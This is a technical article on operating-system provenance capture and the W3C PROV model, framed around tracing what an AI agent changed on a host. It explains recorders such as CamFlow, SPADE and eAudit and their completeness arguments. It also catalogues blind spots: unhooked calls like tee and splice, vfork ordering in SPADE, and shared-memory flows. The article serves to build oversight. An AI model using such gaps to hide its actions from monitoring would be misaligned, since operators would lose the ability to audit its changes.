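# Whole-System Provenance Graphs and the W3C PROV Model for Tracing What AI Agents Changed

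## What a provenance graph records, and the vocabulary of W3C PROV

Provenance is the history of where an object came from and how it reached its present state. The word comes from the art world, where it meant the papers that document a work's origin and successive owners and help a buyer judge whether the work is genuine. In computing, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for the record of where data originated within a system and how it was transformed.

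Whole-system provenance is provenance that an operating system collects for every process on a machine, without the programs' cooperation. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a record that runs from system startup to shutdown. Security investigators use such records to work out how an intruder got in. Operators of AI agents have a closely related problem, because an agent edits files, runs commands and schedules jobs based on a language model's output, and its operator may later need to find those changes.

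### Processes, files, sockets and system calls

A process is a running program. It has its own memory, which other processes normally cannot read, and to reach anything outside that memory it must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Such a request is called a system call. Processes make system calls to open files, read bytes from them, and start new processes. To communicate over a network, a process obtains a socket, an endpoint it can read from and write to much like a file. Because these requests all go through the kernel, a recorder there can log them without any change to the program, whatever language it is written in. The machine whose operating system does the recording is called the host.

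Some system calls matter more than others for tracing provenance. *ProPatrol* (2018), a system for investigating attacks, separates calls that move information between objects from those that set up data structures or destroy objects at the end. For instance, *socketpair* creates two sockets but passes nothing through them. Preparatory calls can still make the record more precise. By tracking *lseek*, which sets the position in a file for the next read or write, ProPatrol can link a read to one part of the file and avoid unnecessary links to the rest.

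A provenance graph is a directed graph made from these events. Its nodes are entities such as processes, files and network connections, and each edge represents one interaction between two of them. According to *PIDSMaker* (2026), a framework for building intrusion detectors on such graphs, an edge typically includes the system call type and a timestamp, and a process node may include the executable's path and command-line arguments. *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for the same kind of graph, gives each edge a start time and an end time and points it in the direction the data moved, from file to process on a read and from process to file on a write. When one process starts another, the edge runs from parent to child.

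### The loop of an AI agent

The kernel treats an AI agent as an ordinary process. The agent's program assembles a text from its standing instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far, and sends it to a language model, usually over a socket to a provider's servers. The context window is all the text the model receives for one call. The response may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. The program carries out the request, adds the result (such as a file's contents or an error message) to the text, and calls the model again. A turn is one model call and the tool calls that its response triggers. A session is one run of the agent, from its start to the end of its last process.

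The model only produces text. The AI agent's process, or a child process it starts, makes the system calls. A kernel-level record of a turn therefore contains some socket traffic, a few reads and writes, and perhaps a new process. The prompt is among the bytes in that traffic and has no node of its own.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to repair a broken sales report. The arrows in the table show the direction of data flow or, where one process starts another, the direction of control.

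| No. | Time | Event | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 09:00 | A spreadsheet program (process V) opens last week's report.csv; nobody has started the AI agent yet | report.csv → V |
| 2 | Day 1, 10:00 | The AI agent (process A) reads issue.md | issue.md → A |
| 3 | Day 1, 10:01 | A fetches a web page over connection W | W → A |
| 4 | Day 1, 10:04 | A writes fix.py | A → fix.py |
| 5 | Day 1, 10:05 | A runs fix.py in a new process, P1 | A → P1, fix.py → P1 |
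| 6 | Day 1, 10:05 | P1 reads sales.csv | sales.csv → P1 |
| 7 | Day 1, 10:06 | P1 writes report.csv | P1 → report.csv |
| 8 | Day 1, 10:08 | A reads the crontab, the list of jobs for the scheduler cron, and writes it back with a nightly entry for fix.py | crontab → A, A → crontab |
| 9 | Day 1, 10:10 | A pushes a commit to a Git server over connection G; the session ends | A → G |
| 10 | Day 2, 02:00 | cron (process C) reads the crontab and runs fix.py in a new process, P2 | crontab → C, C → P2, fix.py → P2 |
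| 11 | Day 2, 02:00 | P2 reads sales.csv and writes report.csv | sales.csv → P2, P2 → report.csv |
| 12 | Day 2, 06:00 | A mail program (process M) reads report.csv and sends it over connection S | report.csv → M, M → S |

A real record would be longer. For example, the push would have its own process, and every turn would add traffic to and from the model provider.

When the graph is drawn, A is in the middle of the first day. Arrows lead into it from issue.md, the web connection and the old crontab, and out of it to fix.py, P1, the new crontab and the Git server. Arrows also lead from fix.py and sales.csv into P1, and one leads from P1 to report.csv. Two files, the crontab and fix.py, connect the second day to the first. cron reads the crontab and starts P2, which repeats what P1 did, and a path then leads from report.csv through the mail program and off the host. Another arrow, dated an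 hour before the session began, leads from report.csv to the spreadsheet program.

Backward tracking starts from one node or event and collects everything that could have affected it. Forward tracking collects everything that the starting point could have affected. Investigators tend to use the two in turn. Pasquier and colleagues describe tracing a port scan back to the attacker's way in, such as an email attachment, and then working forward to find what else the attacker did. In the example, backward tracking from the email on day 2 reaches report.csv, both runs of the script, sales.csv, fix.py, cron, the crontab, A, the issue and the web page. Forward tracking from A yields the session's blast radius, which is everything the session changed or may have influenced. The blast radius includes events 10 to 12, even though the session had ended long before and cron, a legitimate system service,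 started P2.

Event 1 falls outside it, and the reason is the clock. *SPARSE* (2024), a tool for investigating attacks as they happen, gives the usual rule in symbols. Write an edge as (u, v, t), running from u to v at time t. Then there is a dependence between e₁ = (u₁, v₁, t₁) and e₂ = (u₂, v₂, t₂) if

v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂.

The second edge must leave the node that the first edge entered, and it must do so later. Event 7 enters report.csv and event 1 leaves it, so the nodes match. But event 7 happened at 10:06 and event 1 at 09:00, so V is excluded. A search that used only file names would have put the spreadsheet on the operator's list of things to check.

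### Why an edge means "could have influenced"

Events 6 and 7 record that P1 read sales.csv and then wrote report.csv. Every figure in the report may have come from that file, or the script may have hit an error just after the read and written out an empty template. The record contains the same two edges in both cases, because system calls don't show what P1 did in its own memory. The path from sales.csv to report.csv therefore shows only that the first file could have influenced the second. Similarly, A had the web page before it wrote fix.py, but the graph doesn't show whether the page influenced any line of the script.

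Researchers have described the dependencies in provenance graphs as possible ones from early on. In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen built BackTracker to find the files and processes that "could have affected" a suspicious object. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, a 2020 survey, describes possible data and control flow, and notes that system-level provenance tracking produces more false dependencies than taint analysis, which follows labelled data through a program's instructions.

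Shared memory makes the record even less precise, because two processes can each make one system call to attach the same region and then exchange data through it with no further calls. CamFlow, the Linux recorder that Pasquier and colleagues presented in 2017, therefore assumes that any flow into or out of a process is also a flow into or out of the memory it shares.

Recording possible influence is a deliberate choice. A missing edge can hide a real effect, while an extra one casts suspicion on something harmless, and an operator cleaning up after an AI agent will usually prefer the extra edge. The drawback is that searches can return many irrelevant edges. For one of its test attacks, a data leak, *SPARSE* reports a backward search of about 200,000 edges, of which the tool kept about 22 as the critical part. Because the tool itself selected those 22, the ratio is only a rough guide to how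 much of a graph reflects actual rather than possible influence.

### The PROV vocabulary

Kernel recorders, databases and scientific workflow systems all keep provenance in their own formats. PROV is a common vocabulary into which such systems can export their records. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it on 30 April 2013 as a family of 12 documents. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) lists four of them as Recommendations, which are standards that W3C's members have reviewed and its Director has endorsed. These four define the data model, a text notation, an ontology for linked data, and a set of constraints that valid records must satisfy. The other eight are Working Group Notes, which do not carry that endorsement.

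W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a car, a file or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another agent's actions. CamFlow applies these types to an operating system. Files, messages and network packets become entities, processes become activities, and the users and groups on whose behalf the processes run become agents.

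Seven relations, together with those three types, make up the core.

| PROV relation | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | The activity began to make use of the entity | used(P1, sales.csv), event 6 |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity finished producing the entity, which did not exist before | wasGeneratedBy(fix.py, A), event 4 |
| wasInformedBy(activity 2, activity 1) | Activity 2 used some entity that activity 1 generated | wasInformedBy(P1, A), through fix.py |
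| wasDerivedFrom(entity 2, entity 1) | Entity 2 is a transformation or update of entity 1, or someone built it from entity 1 | wasDerivedFrom(report.csv, sales.csv), if the script did use the figures |
| wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent) | The PROV agent had a role in the activity and some responsibility for it | wasAssociatedWith(A, operator) |
| wasAttributedTo(entity, agent) | The PROV agent bears some responsibility for the entity | wasAttributedTo(fix.py, operator) |
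| actedOnBehalfOf(agent 2, agent 1) | Agent 2 acted as the delegate of agent 1 | actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, operator), where "assistant" is the AI agent's software |

PROV represents process creation with wasStartedBy, which is one of its extended relations and not among the seven core ones. Arrows in PROV diagrams point from the future to the past, according to W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013). The arrow for used(P1, sales.csv) therefore runs from P1 to the file, the reverse of the arrow for event 6 above, so anyone who merges a PROV record with a security tool's graph has to reverse one set of arrows.

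In PROV, used and wasGeneratedBy together can show that an input could have influenced an output, while wasDerivedFrom states that it did. A kernel record supplies usage and generation directly. From those two, the rules in W3C's constraints document allow software to infer wasInformedBy. For example, if A generated fix.py and P1 used it, then A informed P1. No such rule exists for wasDerivedFrom. W3C's example is a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Derivation requires usage followed by generation, but these aren't enough to establish it, so whoever writes the record must establish the rest. An accurate translation of events 6 and 7 therefore stops at used and wasGeneratedBy, unless someone has other evidence about what the script did with the sales figures.

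Software also cannot chain these relations freely. W3C notes that wasInformedBy is not transitive, for the same reason that the time rule exists. A service that runs all week might write a file that one program reads on Monday, then read another program's output on Friday. Friday's program informed the service and the service informed Monday's program, but nothing could have passed from Friday's program to Monday's.

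PROV records, and whole-system graphs generally, also have to split objects into versions to keep dependencies consistent with time. In event 8, A reads the crontab and writes it back. If each had only one node, A would depend on the crontab and the crontab on A, and this cycle would mean that a thing could depend on its own future. CamFlow avoids such cycles by giving a process or file a new node whenever information flows into it. In PROV, each version is a separate entity, and a revision is a kind of derivation from the previous version. report.csv therefore has three versions, from last week, event 7 and event 11, and the spreadsheet program used only the first.

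A PROV agent is anything the record marks as responsible, whether or not it is intelligent or autonomous. W3C names three common types, which are persons, organisations and software agents. It defines a software agent as "running software", so a grammar checker or cron qualifies. In CamFlow's mapping, the AI agent of the example is the PROV activity A, not a PROV agent. That activity is associated with the operator's user account, so this kind of record attributes fix.py to the operator as if the operator had typed it by hand.

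PROV can represent the AI agent's software as a PROV agent in its own right, acting on the operator's behalf, although describing its prompts and model calls requires extending the vocabulary. Under W3C's rules, this delegation implies that both the software and the operator were associated with the activity. The operator keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but PROV does not specify how much.

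## How the operating system captures provenance: PASS, SPADE, CamFlow and eBPF tools

In the worked example, event 7 is a single arrow from the process P1 to report.csv. To produce it, a recorder has to intercept the write inside the kernel, identify the process and the file, pass a record to a program outside the kernel, and join that record to the rest of the graph. The systems researchers have built since 2003 differ mainly in where they intercept the write and how much change to the kernel they require.

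### One write, from system call to stored edge

Before P1 can write to report.csv, it has to open the file by name. The kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number such as 3 that stands for the open file. P1 then makes the system call *write* with the descriptor, the data's address in memory and the data's length, but not the file's name. The kernel looks up the descriptor in P1's descriptor table and finds the inode, the kernel object that represents the file regardless of its name. It checks that P1 has permission, copies the data and returns the number of bytes written.

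A recorder can intercept a write at the boundary where system calls enter and leave the kernel. Linux has attachment points there called tracepoints, and Linux Audit, the kernel's built-in logging facility, also records system calls. The recorder gets the call's arguments and return value, so it can distinguish a successful write from a failed one. But the arguments identify the file only by a descriptor number, such as 3. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a recorder that reads Linux Audit logs and works around this by keeping its own copy of the kernel's descriptor table. The copy is accurate only if the recorder also gets every call that opens, duplicates or closes a descriptor.

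A recorder can instead attach to a hook in Linux Security Modules (LSM), the framework that lets access-control systems such as SELinux approve or refuse an access. A hook is a point in the kernel's code where the kernel calls these systems. The recorder receives the kernel's own objects there, so it doesn't have to translate file descriptors. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) covers ordinary file reads and writes with a single hook, which supplies the actor, the open file and whether the access is a read or a write. The hook runs just before the access, so its record shows that the kernel was about to carry out a write, but not whether the write then failed, for example because the disk was full.

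The recorder also needs identifiers that remain valid over a long record. An inode number is unique only within its filesystem, so Hi-Fi combines it with an identifier for the filesystem, and the pair still works after a reboot or when someone moves a USB drive to another machine. File names are less reliable. When Pohly and colleagues ran simulated malware that added a scheduled job, the record showed it writing a new file called root.new, linking that file to the crontab's usual name, root, and removing the name root.new. An AI agent's change to the crontab (event 8) could leave the same pattern. A recorder that tracked only names would not connect the root.new that the agent wrote to the root that cron later read, although both names refer to the same inode. Process numbers are unreliable too, because the kernel reuses them. CamFlow gives each object an identifier that is unique within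 one boot of one machine, and adds identifiers for the boot and the machine to every record.

Next, the record has to leave the kernel. Hi-Fi and CamFlow both use a relay, a ring buffer (a fixed block of memory that the kernel fills and reuses in a circle) that a program outside the kernel can read like a file. Early versions of Hi-Fi also recorded this program's own system calls, so reading one record produced another, and an idle machine generated a constant stream of them. Pohly and colleagues fixed this by marking the program as opaque, which limits the records of its activity to significant changes it makes to the filesystem.

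The last step is to build the graph. CamFlow's kernel code already produces nodes and edges, so event 7 leaves the kernel as a write edge with the identifiers of P1 and report.csv attached. The reading program, camflowd, can convert it to PROV, where it becomes wasGeneratedBy(report.csv, P1). The output comes in small fragments, which software can join by matching identifiers to get the whole graph. A recorder based on system calls must first use the descriptor table it has kept to turn "write, descriptor 3" into two nodes, and then add the edge.

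### BackTracker, PASS and SPADE

King and Chen's BackTracker (2003) began this line of work. It originally ran the monitored operating system in a virtual machine and logged events from the layer underneath. A separate program later built the graph from that log. King and Chen reported that logging slowed a workload heavy in system activity by 9%.

PASS, the Provenance-Aware Storage System, appeared in 2006. Its designers made the storage system responsible for maintaining each file's provenance, much as a filesystem maintains the file's size and modification date. This required large changes to Linux. Pasquier and colleagues, whose team included a PASS developer, counted 87 modified kernel files. The second version of PASS took over two years and several dozen person-months, about a third of which went into moving from Linux 2.4.29 to 2.6.23. The developers never moved it to a newer release.

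Pohly and colleagues argue that investigators need more than the history of files. They describe a worm whose background process contacts a control server over the network but may never contribute to a stored file. If the recorder discarded the process for that reason, nobody could trace the suspicious connection back to the break-in. Investigators would have the same problem with an AI agent that read a password file and sent its contents to a server without saving anything.

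In SPADE, which Gehani and Tariq described in 2012, modules called reporters collect events, a central component buffers and filters them, and other modules handle storage and queries. Because these parts are separate, an operator can change the source of events without changing the database. Gehani and Tariq call the central component a provenance kernel, though it is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. SPADE's graphs follow the Open Provenance Model, a predecessor of PROV with similar relations, including used and wasGeneratedBy.

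TRACE uses SPADE with a reporter for Linux Audit, so its developers did not have to modify the kernel's source code. The quality of the record depends on which system calls the operator configures Linux Audit to log. Irshad and colleagues started with 47 calls. After the first of five exercises in which an independent team attacked their machines, they concluded that 12 critical calls were missing. By the fifth exercise they were logging 66. They also had to write a loadable kernel module, because Linux Audit does not report the local end of a network connection.

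### Hi-Fi and CamFlow: recording at LSM hooks

Hi-Fi uses LSM hooks because some actions, such as those the kernel takes itself, never pass through the system-call boundary. When a program runs a script, for example, the kernel starts the script's interpreter without a separate system call for a recorder to capture. LSM's designers had also noted that interception at the boundary is vulnerable to races, because a program's thread can change a file name in memory after the recorder reads it but before the kernel does.

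Hi-Fi generates provenance at 25 hooks, which cover files, program execution, credentials, sockets, message queues and shared memory. The existing hook for receiving a network message ran before the message had arrived, so Pohly and colleagues added one that runs afterwards, along with two for datagrams, which are messages sent without a lasting connection. They also kept the program that processes records separate from the kernel code, so that an administrator could send the records straight to another machine.

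CamFlow (2017) uses the same approach but modifies fewer kernel files. Linux can consult several security modules in sequence, and CamFlow's hook runs last so that it does not record accesses that another module has blocked. LSM has no suitable hook for outgoing network packets, so CamFlow captures those through NetFilter, Linux's packet-filtering framework. Pasquier and colleagues counted nine modified kernel files, against 74 for Linux Provenance Modules, Hi-Fi's successor, though both projects changed a little over 2,000 lines of code. The largest kernel upgrade they reported, from Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9, produced conflicts in eight lines.

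CamFlow still needs its own build of the kernel. According to its documentation, ready-made packages are available only for Fedora, and most testing takes place in virtual machines. Irshad and colleagues also object that LSM-based recorders produce events so low-level that analysts struggle to match them to what an application did. For instance, opening one file can make CamFlow record permission checks for each directory on the path as well as the open itself.

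### eBPF collectors

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel without changing or rebuilding it. Before loading such a program, the kernel verifies that it is safe, for example that it has no unbounded loops and does not access memory improperly. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, attached eBPF programs to the tracepoints of 80 system calls. They avoided LSM hooks for practical reasons: eBPF can attach to those hooks as well, but on some distributions, such as Ubuntu, that would mean rebuilding the kernel with different options. *saBPF*, the tool that *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* (2021) introduced, does use LSM hooks and accepts that limitation.

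Commercial products have also moved to eBPF. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint security product now uses an eBPF sensor, and from version 101.2408.0000 it no longer supports Linux Audit as a supplementary source of events.

| System | Interception point | Route out of the kernel | Existing kernel files modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, second version | System calls, in a modified kernel | Log files on disk | 87 |
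| SPADE with Linux Audit | System calls, through built-in logging | Netlink, a socket-like channel | None |
| Hi-Fi | LSM hooks and NetFilter | Relay buffer | 74, counted for its successor |
| CamFlow | LSM hooks and NetFilter | One relay buffer per processor core | 9 |
| eAudit | Tracepoints of 80 system calls | Per-core caches, then a shared ring buffer | None |

The main difficulty for eAudit was getting records out of the kernel quickly enough. Placing a message in the ring buffer takes time t_q, and waking the program that reads it takes time t_s. If each message contains p records and the kernel wakes the reader once every w messages, the buffering cost per record is

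O = t_q/p + t_s/(w·p).

On a 12-core machine, Sekar and colleagues measured t_q at about 0.8 microseconds and t_s at about 2.9, so sending every record separately would take 3.7 microseconds per system call. With their choice of p = 100 and w = 8, the time falls to about 0.01 microseconds.

Batching also leaves records in memory for longer. With N processor cores, up to L = (N + w)·p records can be waiting, or 2,000 on the 12-core machine. When low cost and a short queue matter equally, the quantity to minimise is the product

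O·L = (t_q + t_s/w)(N + w),

in which p cancels out. The minimum is at w = √(N·t_s/t_q), or about 6.6 here. The product barely changes between 5 and 10, which is why a default of 8 is reasonable.

This calculation assumes a steady flow of events. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar later found that records could stay in eAudit's per-core caches for several seconds on a lightly loaded machine, because too few new events arrived to push them out. A host running an AI agent is likely to be lightly loaded, since the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Mishra and Sekar's replacement, WinSeal, keeps the delay below 10 milliseconds by letting other cores empty a cache.

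### Versions of files and processes

AI agent sessions regularly produce a pattern that would put a cycle in the graph. When A starts P1, it typically collects the script's printed output through a pipe, a channel that one process writes to and another reads from. The worked example left out this pipe. With one node per object, the edges A → P1 (start), P1 → pipe (write) and pipe → A (read) form a cycle. A search that followed these edges would conclude that fix.py depended on the script's output, even though A wrote fix.py before the script ran.

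In CamFlow, a write creates a new version of the file or pipe, and a read creates a new version of the process. The table applies this rule to the exchange between A and P1, leaving out the loading of the script and its interpreter.

| Event | Edge for the event | Edge from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| A writes fix.py | A v1 → fix.py v1 | None, as the file is new |
| A starts P1 | A v1 → P1 v1 | None, as the process is new |
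| P1 reads sales.csv | sales.csv v1 → P1 v2 | P1 v1 → P1 v2 |
| P1 prints to the pipe | P1 v2 → pipe v2 | pipe v1 → pipe v2 |
| A reads the pipe | pipe v2 → A v2 | A v1 → A v2 |

The path now runs from A v1 to A v2. Each event creates a new version of the node its edge enters, so every step along a path reaches a newer node and no path can return to its start. fix.py depends only on A v1. The crontab, which A changes two minutes later, depends on a later version of A and therefore possibly on sales.csv, because anything the script printed from that file is in the context window by then.

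The CamFlow documentation includes a record in which one process writes to a pipe and reads the data back. Version 15 of the process writes version 11 of the pipe, and version 16 of the process reads it. These two operations produce four PROV relations: wasGeneratedBy for the write, used for the read, wasDerivedFrom between the two versions of the pipe, and wasInformedBy between the two versions of the process.

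To reduce this growth, CamFlow has an option to create a new version only when needed to avoid a cycle. If P1 reads ten files before it writes anything, a single version of P1 can receive all ten reads, since a node with no outgoing edges cannot be part of a cycle. Another option merges consecutive edges of the same type, so three reads of a file appear as one. The documentation warns against this kind of compression in security audits, where the number and timing of the reads may matter.

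Hi-Fi leaves cycles to be handled by the program that processes its records. That program can keep one node per object and apply the time rule during each search. Versioning instead builds the order of events into the graph at capture time, so an ordinary search follows that order without checking timestamps.

### What capture costs

Hi-Fi's 2012 benchmarks showed little slowdown. Reads took 6.2% longer, and most other system calls were within about 1% of the unmodified kernel. Compiling the Linux kernel took 110 seconds instead of 107. PostMark, a benchmark that simulates a mail server's file activity, ran at 2,083 transactions per second with and without Hi-Fi.

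Pasquier and colleagues tested CamFlow in 2017 on a laptop-class processor. They compared whole-system capture with selective capture, in which an operator names the files, programs, users or network addresses to record.

| Workload (CamFlow, 2017) | No capture | Whole-system | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stat*, a call that reads a file's metadata | 0.39 µs | 0.78 µs (100%) | 0.50 µs (28%) |
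| Open and close a file | 0.88 µs | 1.59 µs (80%) | 1.04 µs (18%) |
| Execute a program | 287 µs | 296 µs (3%) | 289 µs (<1%) |
| Compile the Linux kernel | 433 s | 442 s (2%) | 429 s (0%) |
| PostMark | 71 s | 79 s (11%) | 75 s (6%) |

Even a large percentage increase on an individual call can add little time, because the calls are so short. Doubling the time of *stat* adds 0.39 microseconds, while the 3% increase for executing a program adds 9 microseconds. Server programs make many short calls, so they slowed more than the kernel build did. With whole-system capture, Apache handled 12% fewer requests per second, and the Redis database handled 22% fewer for its hardest-hit operation. The kernel build is probably the closest of these workloads to a coding agent's session, since the agent also runs compilers and reads and writes source files.

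The selective capture column in the table mostly measures the overhead on programs that are not being recorded. According to Pasquier and colleagues, the selective runs include the overhead of checking each event against the policy but not of recording it. A recorded AI agent would therefore have overhead closer to the whole-system figure. With selective capture, CamFlow can start from one program and record everything that receives information from it, directly or through other objects. This suits forward tracking from an AI agent. It is less suitable for backward tracking, because the history of an input before the agent touched it may not be in the record.

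Sekar and colleagues later questioned CamFlow's performance figures. When they ran PostMark at full speed, they measured roughly the slowdown published in 2017, but CamFlow was dropping most events. They then slowed the benchmarks until each recorder captured at least 90% of events, and compared the recorder's processor time with the benchmark's own. For CamFlow the ratio was 362% on PostMark and 583% on a script that repeatedly launched a small program. These ratios aren't directly comparable with the 2017 slowdowns, because the new tests ran CamFlow in a virtual machine, and work done by a separate process on a spare core may not delay the benchmark at all. Still, the new tests show that the 2017 slowdowns did not include the full overhead of processing every record.

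Linux Audit has high overhead for a related reason. Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, found that its filters inside the kernel added little overhead, and that most of the overhead came from sending records through Netlink and writing them to disk. They reduced the overhead from more than 40% to less than 15% by discarding redundant events before they left the kernel.

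On the same two tests in 2024, eAudit's recorder used 4% to 5% as much processor time as the benchmark itself. But programs took about 18% longer to finish on average across seven benchmarks and several core counts, or 5.8% longer without the three benchmarks chosen to push the system-call rate to its limit. WinSeal, which builds on eAudit, has a total overhead of 9.5% on system-call-intensive workloads that use every core, and 15% when it also adds a cryptographic code to each record to expose tampering.

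## What "complete" capture guarantees, and what it does not

An operator who searches forward from an AI agent's process wants to treat everything outside the result as untouched. In the worked example, that means trusting that the graph is not missing an arrow from A to some other file. Justifying that trust requires an argument about every route data can take through the kernel. Developers of provenance recorders have borrowed this argument from access control.

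### The reference-monitor argument

A reference monitor checks every access to protected objects. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set three conditions for one. It must see every access (complete mediation), other programs must not be able to disable or alter it (tamper resistance), and someone must be able to verify that it works correctly (verifiability). *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) applied these conditions to provenance in Linux Provenance Modules, the successor to Hi-Fi.

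They first defined the set of objects that the record must cover, which they call controlled data types. These are files, inodes, superblocks (which describe whole filesystems), socket buffers, semaphores, shared memory, and the messages and queues that processes use to communicate. The completeness claim then has four steps:

1. Every interaction with a controlled data type is a security-sensitive operation.
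2. An LSM authorisation hook precedes every security-sensitive operation, as earlier researchers had verified.
3. Linux Provenance Modules adds a provenance hook directly after each authorisation hook, more than 170 in all.
4. A provenance hook therefore lies on every path to a controlled data type.

Bates and colleagues did not formally verify their own system. Their case for completeness, and for the third condition, rests on the second step.

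The position of the provenance hook determines which events the record contains. When a program opens a file, the kernel looks up the inode, checks for errors, applies the ordinary file permissions and consults the LSM. The provenance hook runs only if all of these allow the access, just before the kernel opens the file. Bates and colleagues chose this order so that the graph describes only accesses that the kernel had authorised. If an AI agent tried to read a password file and the kernel refused, the graph would not show the attempt. Bates and colleagues argue that refusals belong in the access-control system's own log, so an operator also needs that log to know what an agent attempted.

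### Protecting the recorder

In Linux, any loaded kernel module can read and change all of the kernel's memory, so a recorder in the kernel cannot defend itself against the rest of the kernel. Bates and colleagues therefore assume that the kernel is trustworthy when the administrator installs it, and try to keep it that way. At boot, a security chip stores cryptographic hashes of the kernel and the recorder, which lets another machine check that the host is running the expected software. After boot, an SELinux policy restricts what each process may access. The part of the policy that protects the recorder and its storage is only 135 lines long. Hi-Fi could not run alongside SELinux without a third-party patch, because it occupied the kernel's only slot for a security module.

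Linux Provenance Modules also refuses any operation for which it cannot generate a record. According to Bates and colleagues, if someone exhausted the recorder's resources, the host would stop working but the record would remain accurate. Few operators would accept that outage on a machine that also serves customers.

The framework has a gateway that accepts records from ordinary programs, which can report information the kernel can't see. Bates and colleagues demonstrated it with *mogrify*, an image converter that reads a.png and b.png and writes a.jpg and b.jpg. Based on the system calls alone, each output could depend on both inputs. A modified version of the converter reports which input produced which output, and the recorder adds the corresponding wasDerivedFrom relations. Before accepting a report, the recorder finds the sending program's file and checks that the hash the kernel took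 when the program started is on an approved list.

This check shows that the program was unmodified when it started, but it does not detect whether someone takes over the program later. It could confirm that an AI agent's software is an approved version, but not that the model's account of its actions is accurate.

In the 2015 benchmarks, recording increased the time to compile the Linux kernel from 598 to 614 seconds (2.7%) and the time for PostMark from 25 to 27 seconds (7.5%). The largest slowdown came from an optional feature that signs every outgoing network packet so that other hosts can trust its provenance. The feature reduced throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second, or to about 1,600 when it signed once per ten packets.

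### Checking the hooks

The second step of the completeness argument came from access control research. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) built tools to check that LSM hooks ensure the necessary authorisations. Provenance instead needs a hook wherever data moves.

Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux*, tested that requirement with a plugin for the GCC compiler. The plugin treats each system call as a graph of instructions. It starts at the instructions that move data and follows every path backwards until it reaches a hook or the beginning of the call. Some paths without a hook can never run, because the conditions along them contradict each other, so the plugin passes those conditions to a solver. Let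 F be the set of paths that move data, H the set that pass through a hook, and I the set of impossible paths. Mediation is complete if and only if

F \ H ⊆ I,

which means that every data-moving path without a hook is impossible.

The calls for reading and writing files, starting processes, and sending or receiving single network messages all passed. But *tee*, which copies data from one pipe to another, had no hook, and neither did the two calls for POSIX message queues. *splice* lacked a hook when it moved data between two pipes, and three other calls each had one possible path without a hook. Linux Provenance Modules places all its hooks behind existing ones, except one for network messages, so it would inherit any such gap in the kernel it runs on. The analysis is also limited by its use of heuristics to decide which instructions move data.

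CamFlow's developers responded by maintaining a patch that adds the missing hooks. For CamQuery, a 2018 extension of CamFlow that can analyse provenance inside the kernel as it is produced, Pasquier and colleagues also used static analysis to check what each hook records. Their software reads the kernel's source code and models the nodes and edges that each hook can generate. For each system call, it combines the models of the hooks that the call can reach. Someone who knows the kernel well then compares the combined model with what the call should produce. The analysis runs again whenever CamFlow's code changes, so a new kernel version that alters a call should produce a visibly different model. Pasquier and colleagues present this as a first attempt at formalisation. They had not verified that CamFlow publishes events in the right order, and the models describe what the code could record,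 which may differ from what it records when it runs.

### One system call, three recorders

*ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) measures what provenance recorders actually output for individual system calls. It compiles two versions of a small program that differ only in whether they make one system call. It runs each version several times under a recorder, discards details that vary between runs, such as timestamps, and subtracts one graph from the other. What remains is the recorder's representation of that call.

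They compared SPADE with Linux Audit, CamFlow, and OPUS, which intercepts calls to the standard C library outside the kernel. The results apply to the default settings of the versions available in 2019.

| Event | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or write a file | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Rename a file | Two nodes, for the old and new names | About a dozen nodes | A new path attached to the file's node |
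| Create a symbolic link | Recorded | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Change a file's owner (*chown*) | Not recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Copy between pipes (*tee*) | Not recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| Start a process with *vfork* | Child recorded, with no link to its parent | Recorded | Recorded |
| Attempt a forbidden rename | Not recorded | Recorded as failed | Not recorded |

CamFlow's result for *tee* is consistent with the patch that added the missing hooks. SPADE's result for *vfork* would matter more to someone tracing an AI agent. *vfork* starts a child process and suspends the parent, and Linux Audit reports a system call only when it finishes. SPADE therefore received the records of the child's activity before the record of the call that created it, and did not connect the child to its parent. If an AI agent started a code formatter this way, a forward search from the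 agent could miss every file the formatter changed, even though the writes were all recorded.

The tests also uncovered bugs. One SPADE filter that should have merged repeated reads and writes had no effect, because two parts of the software used different names for the same property. Chan and colleagues tested 22 families of system calls, out of more than 300 calls. They tested only one call at a time, in programs without concurrency. They point out that a full proof of completeness would need a formal model of Linux, and none exists.

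### Flows without an event

Even a hook on every relevant call misses reads and writes through shared memory and memory-mapped files, because processes can make them without system calls. *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) treats each such memory mapping as a continuous flow from the call that creates it to the call that removes it. If process A shares memory with B, and B with C, then A and C are also connected through B.

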